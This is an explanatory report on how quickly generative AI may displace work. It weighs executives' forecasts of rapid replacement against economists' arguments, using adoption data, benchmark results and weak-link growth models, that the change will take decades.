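# How fast generative AI can displace work

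## What counts as displacing work, and how its speed is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Earlier office software followed rules that programmers wrote, whereas generative AI learns patterns from examples, which lets it draft a letter, answer a customer's complaint or write a program. Some executives of AI companies expect it to do much white-collar work within a few years. Many economists expect the change to take decades, because electricity and computers took about that long to alter how people worked. Others expect hiring to slow well before total employment falls.

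Displacement, in this debate, means that a machine does work that people once did. The employer may have dismissed the worker, moved them to other duties, or never hired anyone. The net employment effect is the number of jobs lost to a technology minus the number it creates or sustains elsewhere, so a technology can displace a great deal of work and leave total employment about the same.

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from treating four stages as one: AI becomes able to do a task, people use it for that task, employers reorganize work around it, and fewer people hold the affected jobs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes similar distinctions and explains why employers may not replace workers with AI that can do their tasks. An employer compares the full cost of each option, including setup and mistakes, so AI can be cheaper to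 run but more expensive overall. A prediction about what models will be able to do in 2028 therefore concerns only the first stage, and a count of firms with chatbot subscriptions concerns only the second.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. The US government's O*NET database, which much of the research uses, lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A machine that takes over one task changes the job but seldom eliminates it. The economist Alex Imas and a co-author explain in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026) that if a machine takes over one task in a 20-task job, the employer still needs a person for the other 19, whereas a single-task job disappears along with its task. They place long-haul truck driving near the single-task end and say a management consultant has at least seven or eight tasks.

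Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In the best-known estimate, *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this test. About 15 percent of all US tasks passed it with a chatbot alone, and between 47 and 56 percent passed once the raters allowed for software built on top of the model. Most of the exposure therefore depended on software that still had to be built.

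Readers often mistake such figures for forecasts of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues offered no timetable and did not separate tasks AI would take from tasks it would help people do faster. Their raters also had the models of early 2023 in mind, so the scores probably understate what models can do in late 2026. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* (2026) cites work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, who found that scores produced with the help of a language model change substantially when researchers switch models.

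An occupation's average exposure score can also be misleading. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied AI and machine learning in American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before chatbots. High average exposure lowered employers' demand for an occupation, but when the exposure fell on only a few tasks, workers could shift their effort to the others, which offset part of the loss.

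### From ability to use, and from use to reorganization

Adoption is actual use, which economists measure as a share of workers or of firms. It is far lower than exposure. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the Eloundou scores with records of what its customers used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, for example, had a full exposure score but showed no sign of use. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all hold use back. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat because it leaves out the use of other companies' models.

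Workers in occupations more exposed to generative AI are much more likely to use it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) finds this in a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12 percent used generative AI for their job, with country figures ranging from under 3 percent to about a quarter, though use has spread a good deal since. The link between exposure and use was stronger among workers who had degrees, did analytical work or had a say in decisions at their workplace. Two countries with the same mix of occupations can thus adopt the technology at different speeds.

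Most surveys count someone who opens a chatbot once a week the same as someone who has handed half their job to it. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this problem in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), noting that most businesses with AI were still experimenting or running pilots. Reorganization begins when a firm redesigns its processes, retrains staff and changes who does what. Economists call spending on these changes complementary investment.

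General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, typically require work to be reorganized. They spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models qualify, though their evidence mainly concerns the first of these traits. Early data showed little sign of reorganization. Henseke detected no effect of AI adoption on whether workers reported gaining or losing tasks, but most of the survey's fieldwork took place in the first half of 2024, when few firms had had time to reorganize.

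### What a 5 percent saving does to jobs

A small calculation connects these ideas. Take an occupation in which 40 percent of the tasks are exposed. Half the employers use AI, and each of them saves a quarter of the time its staff spend on the exposed tasks. If all tasks take equal time and all employers are the same size, the labor saved across the occupation is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

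Whether 5 percent of the jobs disappear depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes employment in an industry as L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at price p and A is output per worker. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which that quantity rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, employment rises when ε is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. In the example, the old output needs only 95 percent of the old labor, so A is multiplied by 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and employment by 1.053^(ε − 1).

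| Price elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy the same amount) | none | −5.0% |
| 0.5 | +2.6% | −2.5% |
| 1 | +5.3% | none |
| 2 | +10.8% | +5.3% |

The lower rows have precedents. In American cotton textiles, by Bessen's figures, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. But the table overstates employment because it treats wages as the only cost. If wages are half the cost of the product, a 5 percent labor saving cuts the price by only 2.5 percent, and demand needs an elasticity of about 2 to keep employment level. Paying for the AI raises the required elasticity further.

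Output and employment may also both stay the same. Each firm that uses AI saves 10 percent of its working time, but a manager has to rearrange the duties of ten people who each have a tenth of their time free before the firm can do without one of them. Until then the time may go into slower work, longer breaks or tasks that nobody had got round to. Henseke cites a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which chatbot users spent most of the saved time on other work and little on leisure, with no effect yet on earnings or hours.

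New tasks, meaning work that did not exist before a technology and for which employers hire people, also counteract displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting rise in labor demand a reinstatement effect. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the preceding three decades partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to weaker reinstatement. In the Danish study, about 8 percent of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks arising from AI, as did 17 percent of those whose employers actively promoted it. These tasks may be small additions to existing jobs, such as checking a chatbot's output, so they are weak evidence that AI is creating positions.

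### Where displacement appears in the statistics

Displacement can appear in official statistics as layoffs, reduced hiring, or lower hours or pay. Layoffs are the easiest to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* (2026) divides US labor turnover into hires, quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations such as retirements. Hires minus all separations gives the net change in employment. The categories show whether the employer or the worker chose the departure, but not why, so a dismissal because of AI is counted like any other.

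Reduced hiring is harder to notice than layoffs. Suppose an employer of 1,000 clerks now needs 950, and 150 clerks quit or retire each year. It can hire 100 replacements instead of the usual 150 and dismiss nobody. Economists call this attrition. Hires fall by a third that year and employment falls by 5 percent, but layoffs stay at zero, so layoff data alone would not show the change. A hiring slowdown in an exposed occupation may not raise that occupation's unemployment rate either. Anthropic's researchers point out that many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation on record, and some stop looking.

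An employer can also keep everyone but cut their hours, or pay them less for what remains of the job, and headcounts don't measure hours or pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), wages can fall when technology replaces the tasks that required the most expertise, and rise when it replaces those that required the least.

The turnover figures miss some displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count transfers within the same location as hires or separations, so a claims clerk whom an insurer moves to answering phones does not appear in the figures. It also counts outside contractors under their employer of record, so a firm can stop using an agency's translators without adding to its own layoffs.

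### The S-shaped curve and the 10-to-90 time

Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy over time. It usually starts slowly, speeds up as more people see the technology at work, and slows again as the remaining holdouts become fewer. Plotted against time, this makes a stretched S. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, found the shape in cases as far apart as American canals and the founding of Cistercian monasteries. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

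Y(t) = k / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here Y is adoption at time t, k is the ceiling that adoption approaches, m is the date when adoption reaches half of k, and b sets the steepness of the curve.

The 10-to-90 time is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Over that period, the ratio of adopters to eventual adopters who have not yet adopted rises from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. On a logistic curve this ratio multiplies by e^b every year, so the 10-to-90 time is ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b. A technology with b = 0.44 takes ten years, and one with b = 0.15 takes about thirty.

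Grübler measured 31 years for the American canal network, 55 for railways and 12 for the replacement of horses by cars. The last figure is probably 12 because a horse and a car each had a working life of ten to twelve years, so owners switched to cars as their horses wore out. Across 265 American cases the mean was 41 years, but the standard deviation was 42, so the mean is a poor guide to any single technology. The sample also contains few very quick changes, such as clothing fashions, which would have lowered the mean.

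When people fit this curve to AI, they don't know at the start how high adoption will go. While adoption is low, the logistic curve is nearly exponential, so a technology on its way to 20 percent of firms can look just like one on its way to 80 percent. The 10-to-90 time also leaves out the slow beginning, which can be long. The canals took about sixty years to go from 1 to 99 percent.

It also matters whether the curve tracks use of the technology or loss of jobs. "Adoption lag" can mean the delay between a technology becoming usable and its wide use, or the delay between wide use and its measured effects, and the two delays can differ in length. The share of office workers using chatbots could rise from 10 to 90 percent in ten years while their jobs take thirty years to disappear. Jobs could also disappear faster than chatbot use spreads. Imas and a co-author argue that an employer gains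 most from automating the last task left in a job, because only then can it save the whole wage. If they are right, employment in some occupations would hold steady through years of rising use and then drop quickly.

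## The case that AI will replace workers within a few years

The forecasts of the fastest displacement come mostly from people who run AI companies. They see new models before anyone else, and they profit when customers believe the models are very capable. Headlines have often shortened their statements or made them sound stronger, so the original wording and dates matter.

### What the executives forecast

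Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next one to five years. In direct quotations, he describes a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs," and says that companies will go from using AI as an aid to having it do the job in "as little as a couple of years or less."

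An unemployment rate of 10 percent would match the US peak after the 2008 financial crisis. The rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a labor force of about 170 million, reaching 10 percent would put roughly ten million more people out of work. Amodei gave no probability, and his forecast runs until May 2030, so the 2026 figure rules out only the early end of his time range.

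In January 2026, Amodei repeated the forecast in milder terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expected AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, though a disrupted job may still exist. He thought the technology would be ready sooner but allowed extra time because many companies adopt new tools slowly. He said that if progress kept its pace, which he called uncertain, AI would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

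By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said, people will move to the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Employment then holds up only if customers buy about ten times as much. But he also warned that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that the strain could cause "big disruption" (Fortune, 2026). A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss. He expected very powerful AI if current trends held for another year or two, but he put no date on the job losses. Anthropic's companion proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, matches policies to several levels of unemployment.

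*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, November 25, 2026) reports a similar warning from Amodei about entry-level office workers. If the five years run from November 2026, the end of the forecast period has moved from 2030 to late 2031.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter timeline in a Financial Times interview in February 2026. He expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks." The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer "within the next 12 to 18 months." That deadline falls between February and August 2027, so it has not yet passed.

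The Fortune headline on the same interview referred to AI automating all white-collar work, but Suleyman spoke of most tasks. He also did not make clear whether employers would have handed those tasks to AI by then or only could have. If he meant only that they could, his forecast could come true while employment barely changed. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, also cites a much larger claim, about jobs rather than tasks, from Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who said that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States.

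### Why AI might skip the usual delay

People who expect a fast change think AI can avoid most of the reorganization that slowed electricity and computers.

Part of their argument is that businesses can adopt software without building new factories. A manufacturer who wanted to use electric motors well often needed a new building, but an office can start using AI by opening an account. The provider pays for the chips and data centers, and a better model can reach every customer within days. This is probably the strongest part of the case, although AI that is easy to deliver can still be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, far more than most people earn in a day.

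AI can also work through the tools that offices already have. Most office work passes through email, documents, spreadsheets and web browsers, and AI systems can now operate these by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. An insurer can keep its claims software, because the AI can use the same screens as its clerks. The insurer still has to give the AI a login and decide which records it may see and which payments it may approve, and much of what a clerk knows is not written down.

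The next part of the argument concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps, carry them out, check the results and continue until they finish or give up. A chatbot saves a person a few minutes on a task, whereas an agent can take over the whole assignment. Klarna and Salesforce, for example, have given agents part of their customer service work. If an agent can handle every assignment in a job, the employer can save the worker's whole wage.

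Installing a new system is mostly office work, such as connecting databases, writing down procedures and testing the results, and AI can do some of it. According to Amodei's June essay, AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. Suleyman expects that designing a model for a particular organization will become "like creating a podcast or writing a blog." If so, complementary investment will cost less and take less time. AI helps less with tasks that depend on authority, such as deciding who answers for a mistake or persuading a department head to give up staff.

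New firms that start with AI agents may not need to reorganize, because they have no existing staff to dismiss or procedures to rewrite. Amodei argued in January that if established companies are slow to adopt AI, startups will make adoption easier for them or take their customers. His June essay mentions teams of a few people whose businesses bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, but these examples don't show that the money came from competitors with larger staffs. In law, banking and medicine, a new firm also needs licenses and a reputation, which take years to acquire.

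Axios described a scenario in which employers, once agents are good enough, "stop opening up new jobs, stop backfilling existing ones," and then replace the remaining workers almost overnight. All of this assumes that AI can stand in for a worker with little reorganization. If agents need specially prepared instructions and a person to check all their output, someone has to redesign the work first, and much of the old delay returns.

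### What the tests of whole assignments measure

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from skilled jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, across 44 occupations. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and stronger models have followed.

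Those scores support Suleyman's claim about tasks fairly well, but the claim about little reorganization less well, because each GDPval task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files. In most jobs, finding out what the client wants and which files matter is part of the work. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the instructions and left the model to work out the missing context. The model also gets only one attempt at each task, with no colleague to question and no client who changes the brief halfway through.

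The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects, all of which freelancers had already completed for pay, include architectural drawings, video editing and small computer games. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Common failures included corrupted files, unfinished work and poor quality.

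In the autumn of 2025, AI matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on about one in forty freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer and often involved audio, video or 3D models, which agents handled badly at the time. The agents in that first round are more than a year old, so their score is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. The gap between the two tests still matters, because high scores on well-described documents did not carry over to complete commissions.

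METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can handle. It first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needed:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. In its first study, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In later data, the doubling time was closer to four months, and by early 2026 METR's estimates for the best models had passed ten hours. The margins of error were wide because the test contained few tasks that long.

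The growth in the length of software tasks that agents can complete is one of the better arguments for the fast view. At the faster rate, that length doubles every four months. Starting from ten hours in early 2026, agents would reach tasks that take a working week (about 40 hours) in eight months and a working month (about 160 hours) in sixteen. That would be around the middle of 2027, inside Suleyman's window.

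However, an employer who replaces a worker needs a success rate well above 50 percent. When METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, the 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was about 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. If the curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would have reached 99 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This estimate is rough because it is so far from the data, but it shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Software tasks with automatic scoring are also easier to hand over than most office work, because the agent can test its own answer.

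### How much time an unreliable agent saves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed, without human help, research tasks that its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

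Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI concluded that people remain central to AI development. The company is also an unusually favorable workplace for agents, because its staff know the technology better than almost anyone and much of their work is code. An insurance office would probably get worse results from the same agents at first.

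A simple calculation shows what such rates are worth to an employer. Suppose a task takes a person T hours and checking the agent's attempt takes c hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails the person does the whole task. The person's expected time is

c + (1 − p)T

and the agent saves time whenever c is less than pT. The table uses a three-hour task and a half-hour check, with OpenAI's success rates as examples.

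| Agent's success rate | Person's expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 62% |
| 100%, still checked | 0.50 hours | 83% |

An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore still save over a quarter of a person's time. That is enough to reduce hiring if the employer can combine the saved hours. But every row of the table, including the last, still requires a person. To eliminate the position, the employer has to stop checking the agent's work or give the checking to someone else. The calculation is also generous because it assumes that the check catches every error.

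Checking and correcting AI's work can take longer than people realize. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

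Angelo still cited the slowdown in February 2026 as evidence against Suleyman, but that result is now largely out of date. In a follow-up that METR began with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Still, the programmers in the original trial were wrong about the direction of the effect on their own work, so an executive's impression that AI has made a department faster is weak evidence.

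### Reliability, context and accountability

The main objection to predicting replacement within a few years is that a job is more than a collection of assignments. A worker has to be reliable over hundreds of small tasks, know things about the organization that nobody has written down, and take responsibility for the result. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and one mistake spoils the outcome, it completes about 60 percent of ten-step assignments and about 36 percent of twenty-step ones. The view that replacement will take decades relies on a related idea, that one weak part of a process can limit the rest.

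Some of the evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who wrote in July 2026 that AI's abilities were "stubbornly jagged." Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no occupation in the O*NET database in which Claude handled all the tasks. Complex work still depended on people to direct the AI and catch its errors, and users who knew more about a subject succeeded more often and recovered better when the AI went wrong. These findings describe what customers do with Claude, not what it could do, but an employer with a complete substitute for a worker would have little need for expert users.

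Amodei's side can reply that each of these gaps is closing. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, raising the odds of success from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, the success rate would be about 71 percent in May 2027 and 87 percent in December 2027. This projection rests on only two measurements, and the remaining failures may be the hardest to eliminate. Still, anyone who relies on the current failure rate needs a reason to think it will stop falling.

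Missing context is a smaller problem when agents can read a company's messages, files and past cases, although employers still have to give them access. People will also supply some of the missing knowledge as they correct agents' mistakes, much as they do with a new employee.

Accountability will probably be the longest-lasting barrier to replacing workers, since a better model does not change who signs a court filing or a set of accounts. But one person can answer for the work of many AI agents, as a partner in a law firm answers for several associates. Accountability may therefore keep some people in every profession without protecting most of the jobs.

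The objection is also weaker for junior staff, the group in Amodei's original forecast. An experienced colleague already writes their instructions, checks their drafts and takes responsibility for them, so an agent can replace junior staff with less reorganization than replacing the experienced colleague would require. This makes Amodei's forecast, even if its dates are too early, more plausible than Farley's claim about half of all white-collar jobs.

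Supporters of the fast view also expect AI to take much of the new work that it creates. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by saanyaojha, summarizes Amodei's point that the jobs that would normally appear after a wave of automation are the kind of thinking work that AI is also well placed to do. This argument depends on AI being a substitute for workers in general.

### What result would settle the premise

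Higher scores on existing tests won't settle whether AI will replace workers within a few years, because those tests supply the instructions and end after one assignment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, suggests that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or carries out more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46 percent can't be compared directly with the research threshold, because it is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that staff chose to give to agents, and it leaves out the work they kept for themselves.

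Even completing a software project that takes several weeks would show only that AI can do long tasks, not that it can fill an existing job. A direct test would start with a few hundred junior vacancies at ordinary companies, in fields such as bookkeeping, claims handling and paralegal work. Researchers would randomly assign each vacancy to a new hire or an AI agent. The agent would get the same logins, first-week explanations and supervisor as a new employee, and nobody would rewrite the procedures for it. After six months, the researchers would compare the cost, the errors that reached customers and the hours colleagues spent giving instructions, checking work and fixing mistakes.

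If the agents matched the new employees on errors and cost, and took up no more of their colleagues' time, the premise would be right for those jobs, and the speed of replacement would then depend mainly on how quickly employers chose to act. If the agents did most of the assignments well but needed many more hours of support from colleagues, companies would have to reorganize before they could cut the jobs. The results could also differ between bookkeeping and paralegal work, in which case it would make little sense to predict a single date for all white-collar work.

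## The case that replacement will take decades

People who expect replacement to take decades can accept much of what AI companies predict about future models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over several decades. Five months later, in a guide in their newsletter of the same name, they wrote that they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so a new model's performance neither supports nor refutes their view. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, grouped them with the economist Daron Acemoglu as "the patient" in the debate over jobs, and put Amodei and Suleyman among "the alarmed."

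### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organizations to use those products. Invention can move fast because most of it happens on computers. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle, in which a better system could drive on harder roads and so collect better data. But they needed more than two decades, because a mistake can kill someone and each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

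Adoption is slowest where errors do serious harm. The two researchers had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The health software company Epic built a newer tool to detect sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Regulators slow adoption further by requiring evidence that such tools are safe.

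Most office work carries much lower stakes than detecting sepsis, so we can learn little from these examples about how fast a marketing department will change. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI would be slow to spread or that fear of accidents would hold it back for decades. The group's AI 2027 scenario describes a much faster transition.

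For ordinary offices, the case for slow replacement depends more on how organizations learn. Much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, and privacy concerns limit what it will share with an AI provider, so each company may have to work out for itself how to use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old.

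These speed limits explain why replacement should be delayed but not for how long. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of "decades" on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. They attach no probabilities to their forecast and have declined to describe what 2035 or 2045 might look like, which makes the forecast hard to test.

### The forecast of "many decades"

In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured how much the share of American jobs in each group of occupations changed from 1880 onward. The shares changed least from 1990 to 2017. They concluded that inventions often arrive suddenly but occupations change gradually, and that if AI disrupts the labor market, "its impact will unfold over many decades."

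Office work is a precedent for slow replacement. Secretarial, administrative and billing jobs have fallen by more than half as a share of all American jobs since 1990, but that took about three decades, even as computers became far more powerful.

The forecast covers AI's overall effect on the labor market, so some occupations could shrink quickly even if it is correct. It also generalizes from a few earlier technologies. Deming and colleagues reported that the labor market had begun to change much faster after the pandemic, but they could not tell whether this was a temporary result of Covid-19 or an early effect of AI.

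### How weak links limit output

A weak link is a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot make up for it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

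Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this idea into a model of the economy. In a simplified form, with each task's output measured relative to today's, total output is

Y = (Σ aᵢ yᵢ^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1))

Here yᵢ is the output of task i, aᵢ is that task's share of total cost, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If s is above 1, a huge amount of one task can compensate for a shortage of the rest. If s is below 1, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, so as a task's output grows without limit, its term in the sum shrinks to zero. When machines become infinitely productive at tasks with a combined cost share of a, and all other inputs stay the same, only the other tasks' share, 1 − a, remains in the sum:

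Y = (1 − a)^(−s/(1 − s))

Suppose AI can do a fifth of the work at an insurance company, such as drafting letters, instantly and at no cost. Then a = 0.2, and with s = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so output rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times what it was. The gain is only 25 percent because someone still has to investigate the claims and approve the payments. With s = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output rises by about 10 percent.

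They chose 0.3 partly because published estimates of how easily machines substitute for labor average about that, and they argue that substituting one task for another must be harder still. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably be growing.

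In Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if historical patterns continue. That forecast depends on their estimates of how many tasks machines have taken over in the past, which came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this step "heroic," so the exact date deserves less weight than the general mechanism.

Software development is a more direct test, because AI has advanced further there than in most professions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering a product that someone has checked and will answer for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent.

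The weak-link formula can reproduce that result. With s = 0.5, an eightfold gain in writing code raises output by 30 percent if writing code makes up about 26 percent of the work. That share is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. Even if agents wrote perfect code instantly, releases would then rise by only about 36 percent. However, lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because agents may write longer programs. The extra releases may also arrive later than the extra code.

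### Why people move to the remaining tasks

The 25 percent figure assumes that the people who used to draft letters do nothing afterward. In the insurance example, the company already has as many letters as it can use, so an extra one is now worth nothing. Investigation now limits how many claims the company can settle, which makes an extra hour of it worth more than before. The company therefore has a reason to move the letter writers to investigating claims.

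If the work was originally spread evenly across tasks, the remaining 80 percent of tasks now get all of the labor, which is 1.25 times as much as they had before. Output rises by another factor of 1.25, to 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times its original level, a gain of 56 percent instead of 25. If the machines cost nothing, an average hour of work is also worth 56 percent more.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift across the economy. They think that as automation makes a task cheap, people will concentrate on what machines still can't do and spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes Karen Levy's description of truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs, handle paperwork and talk to customers. Imas and a co-author, by contrast, consider long-haul trucking close to a single-task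 job. Whether a self-driving truck eliminates the driver's job or only changes it depends partly on who else could do the other tasks. For example, a depot might employ one inspector for twenty trucks.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

The limit on output loosens as machines take over more tasks. The table uses s = 0.5 and treats the automated tasks as free and unlimited.

| Share of work automated | Output with other inputs fixed | Output if freed workers move |
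|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

Automating the first 20 percent of tasks raises output by a quarter, while going from 80 to 95 percent quadruples it. No real machine is infinitely productive, so the lower rows show only the direction of the effect. They still matter to the debate because someone who expects AI to do nearly all office tasks by 2030 can accept the formula and predict an enormous change. The formula can't be used to predict when that change will happen, because the timing depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks.

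Jones and Tonetti also ran their model with the whole economy automating as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a mathematical limit, not a literal forecast, and the model still takes more than thirty years to reach it. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth in 2040 to be 30 percent a year or more, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

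The weak-link argument also concerns total output, so it doesn't show that workers will keep their jobs once a machine has taken over their own task. Suppose the insurance company's customers want no more insurance than before. Output per worker is 1.56 times as high, so employment falls by 36 percent (1 − 1/1.56). The fall is larger than the fifth of the work that AI took over because unlimited letters partly make up for having fewer people on the other tasks. Employment holds steady only if lower prices lead customers to buy 56 percent more insurance.

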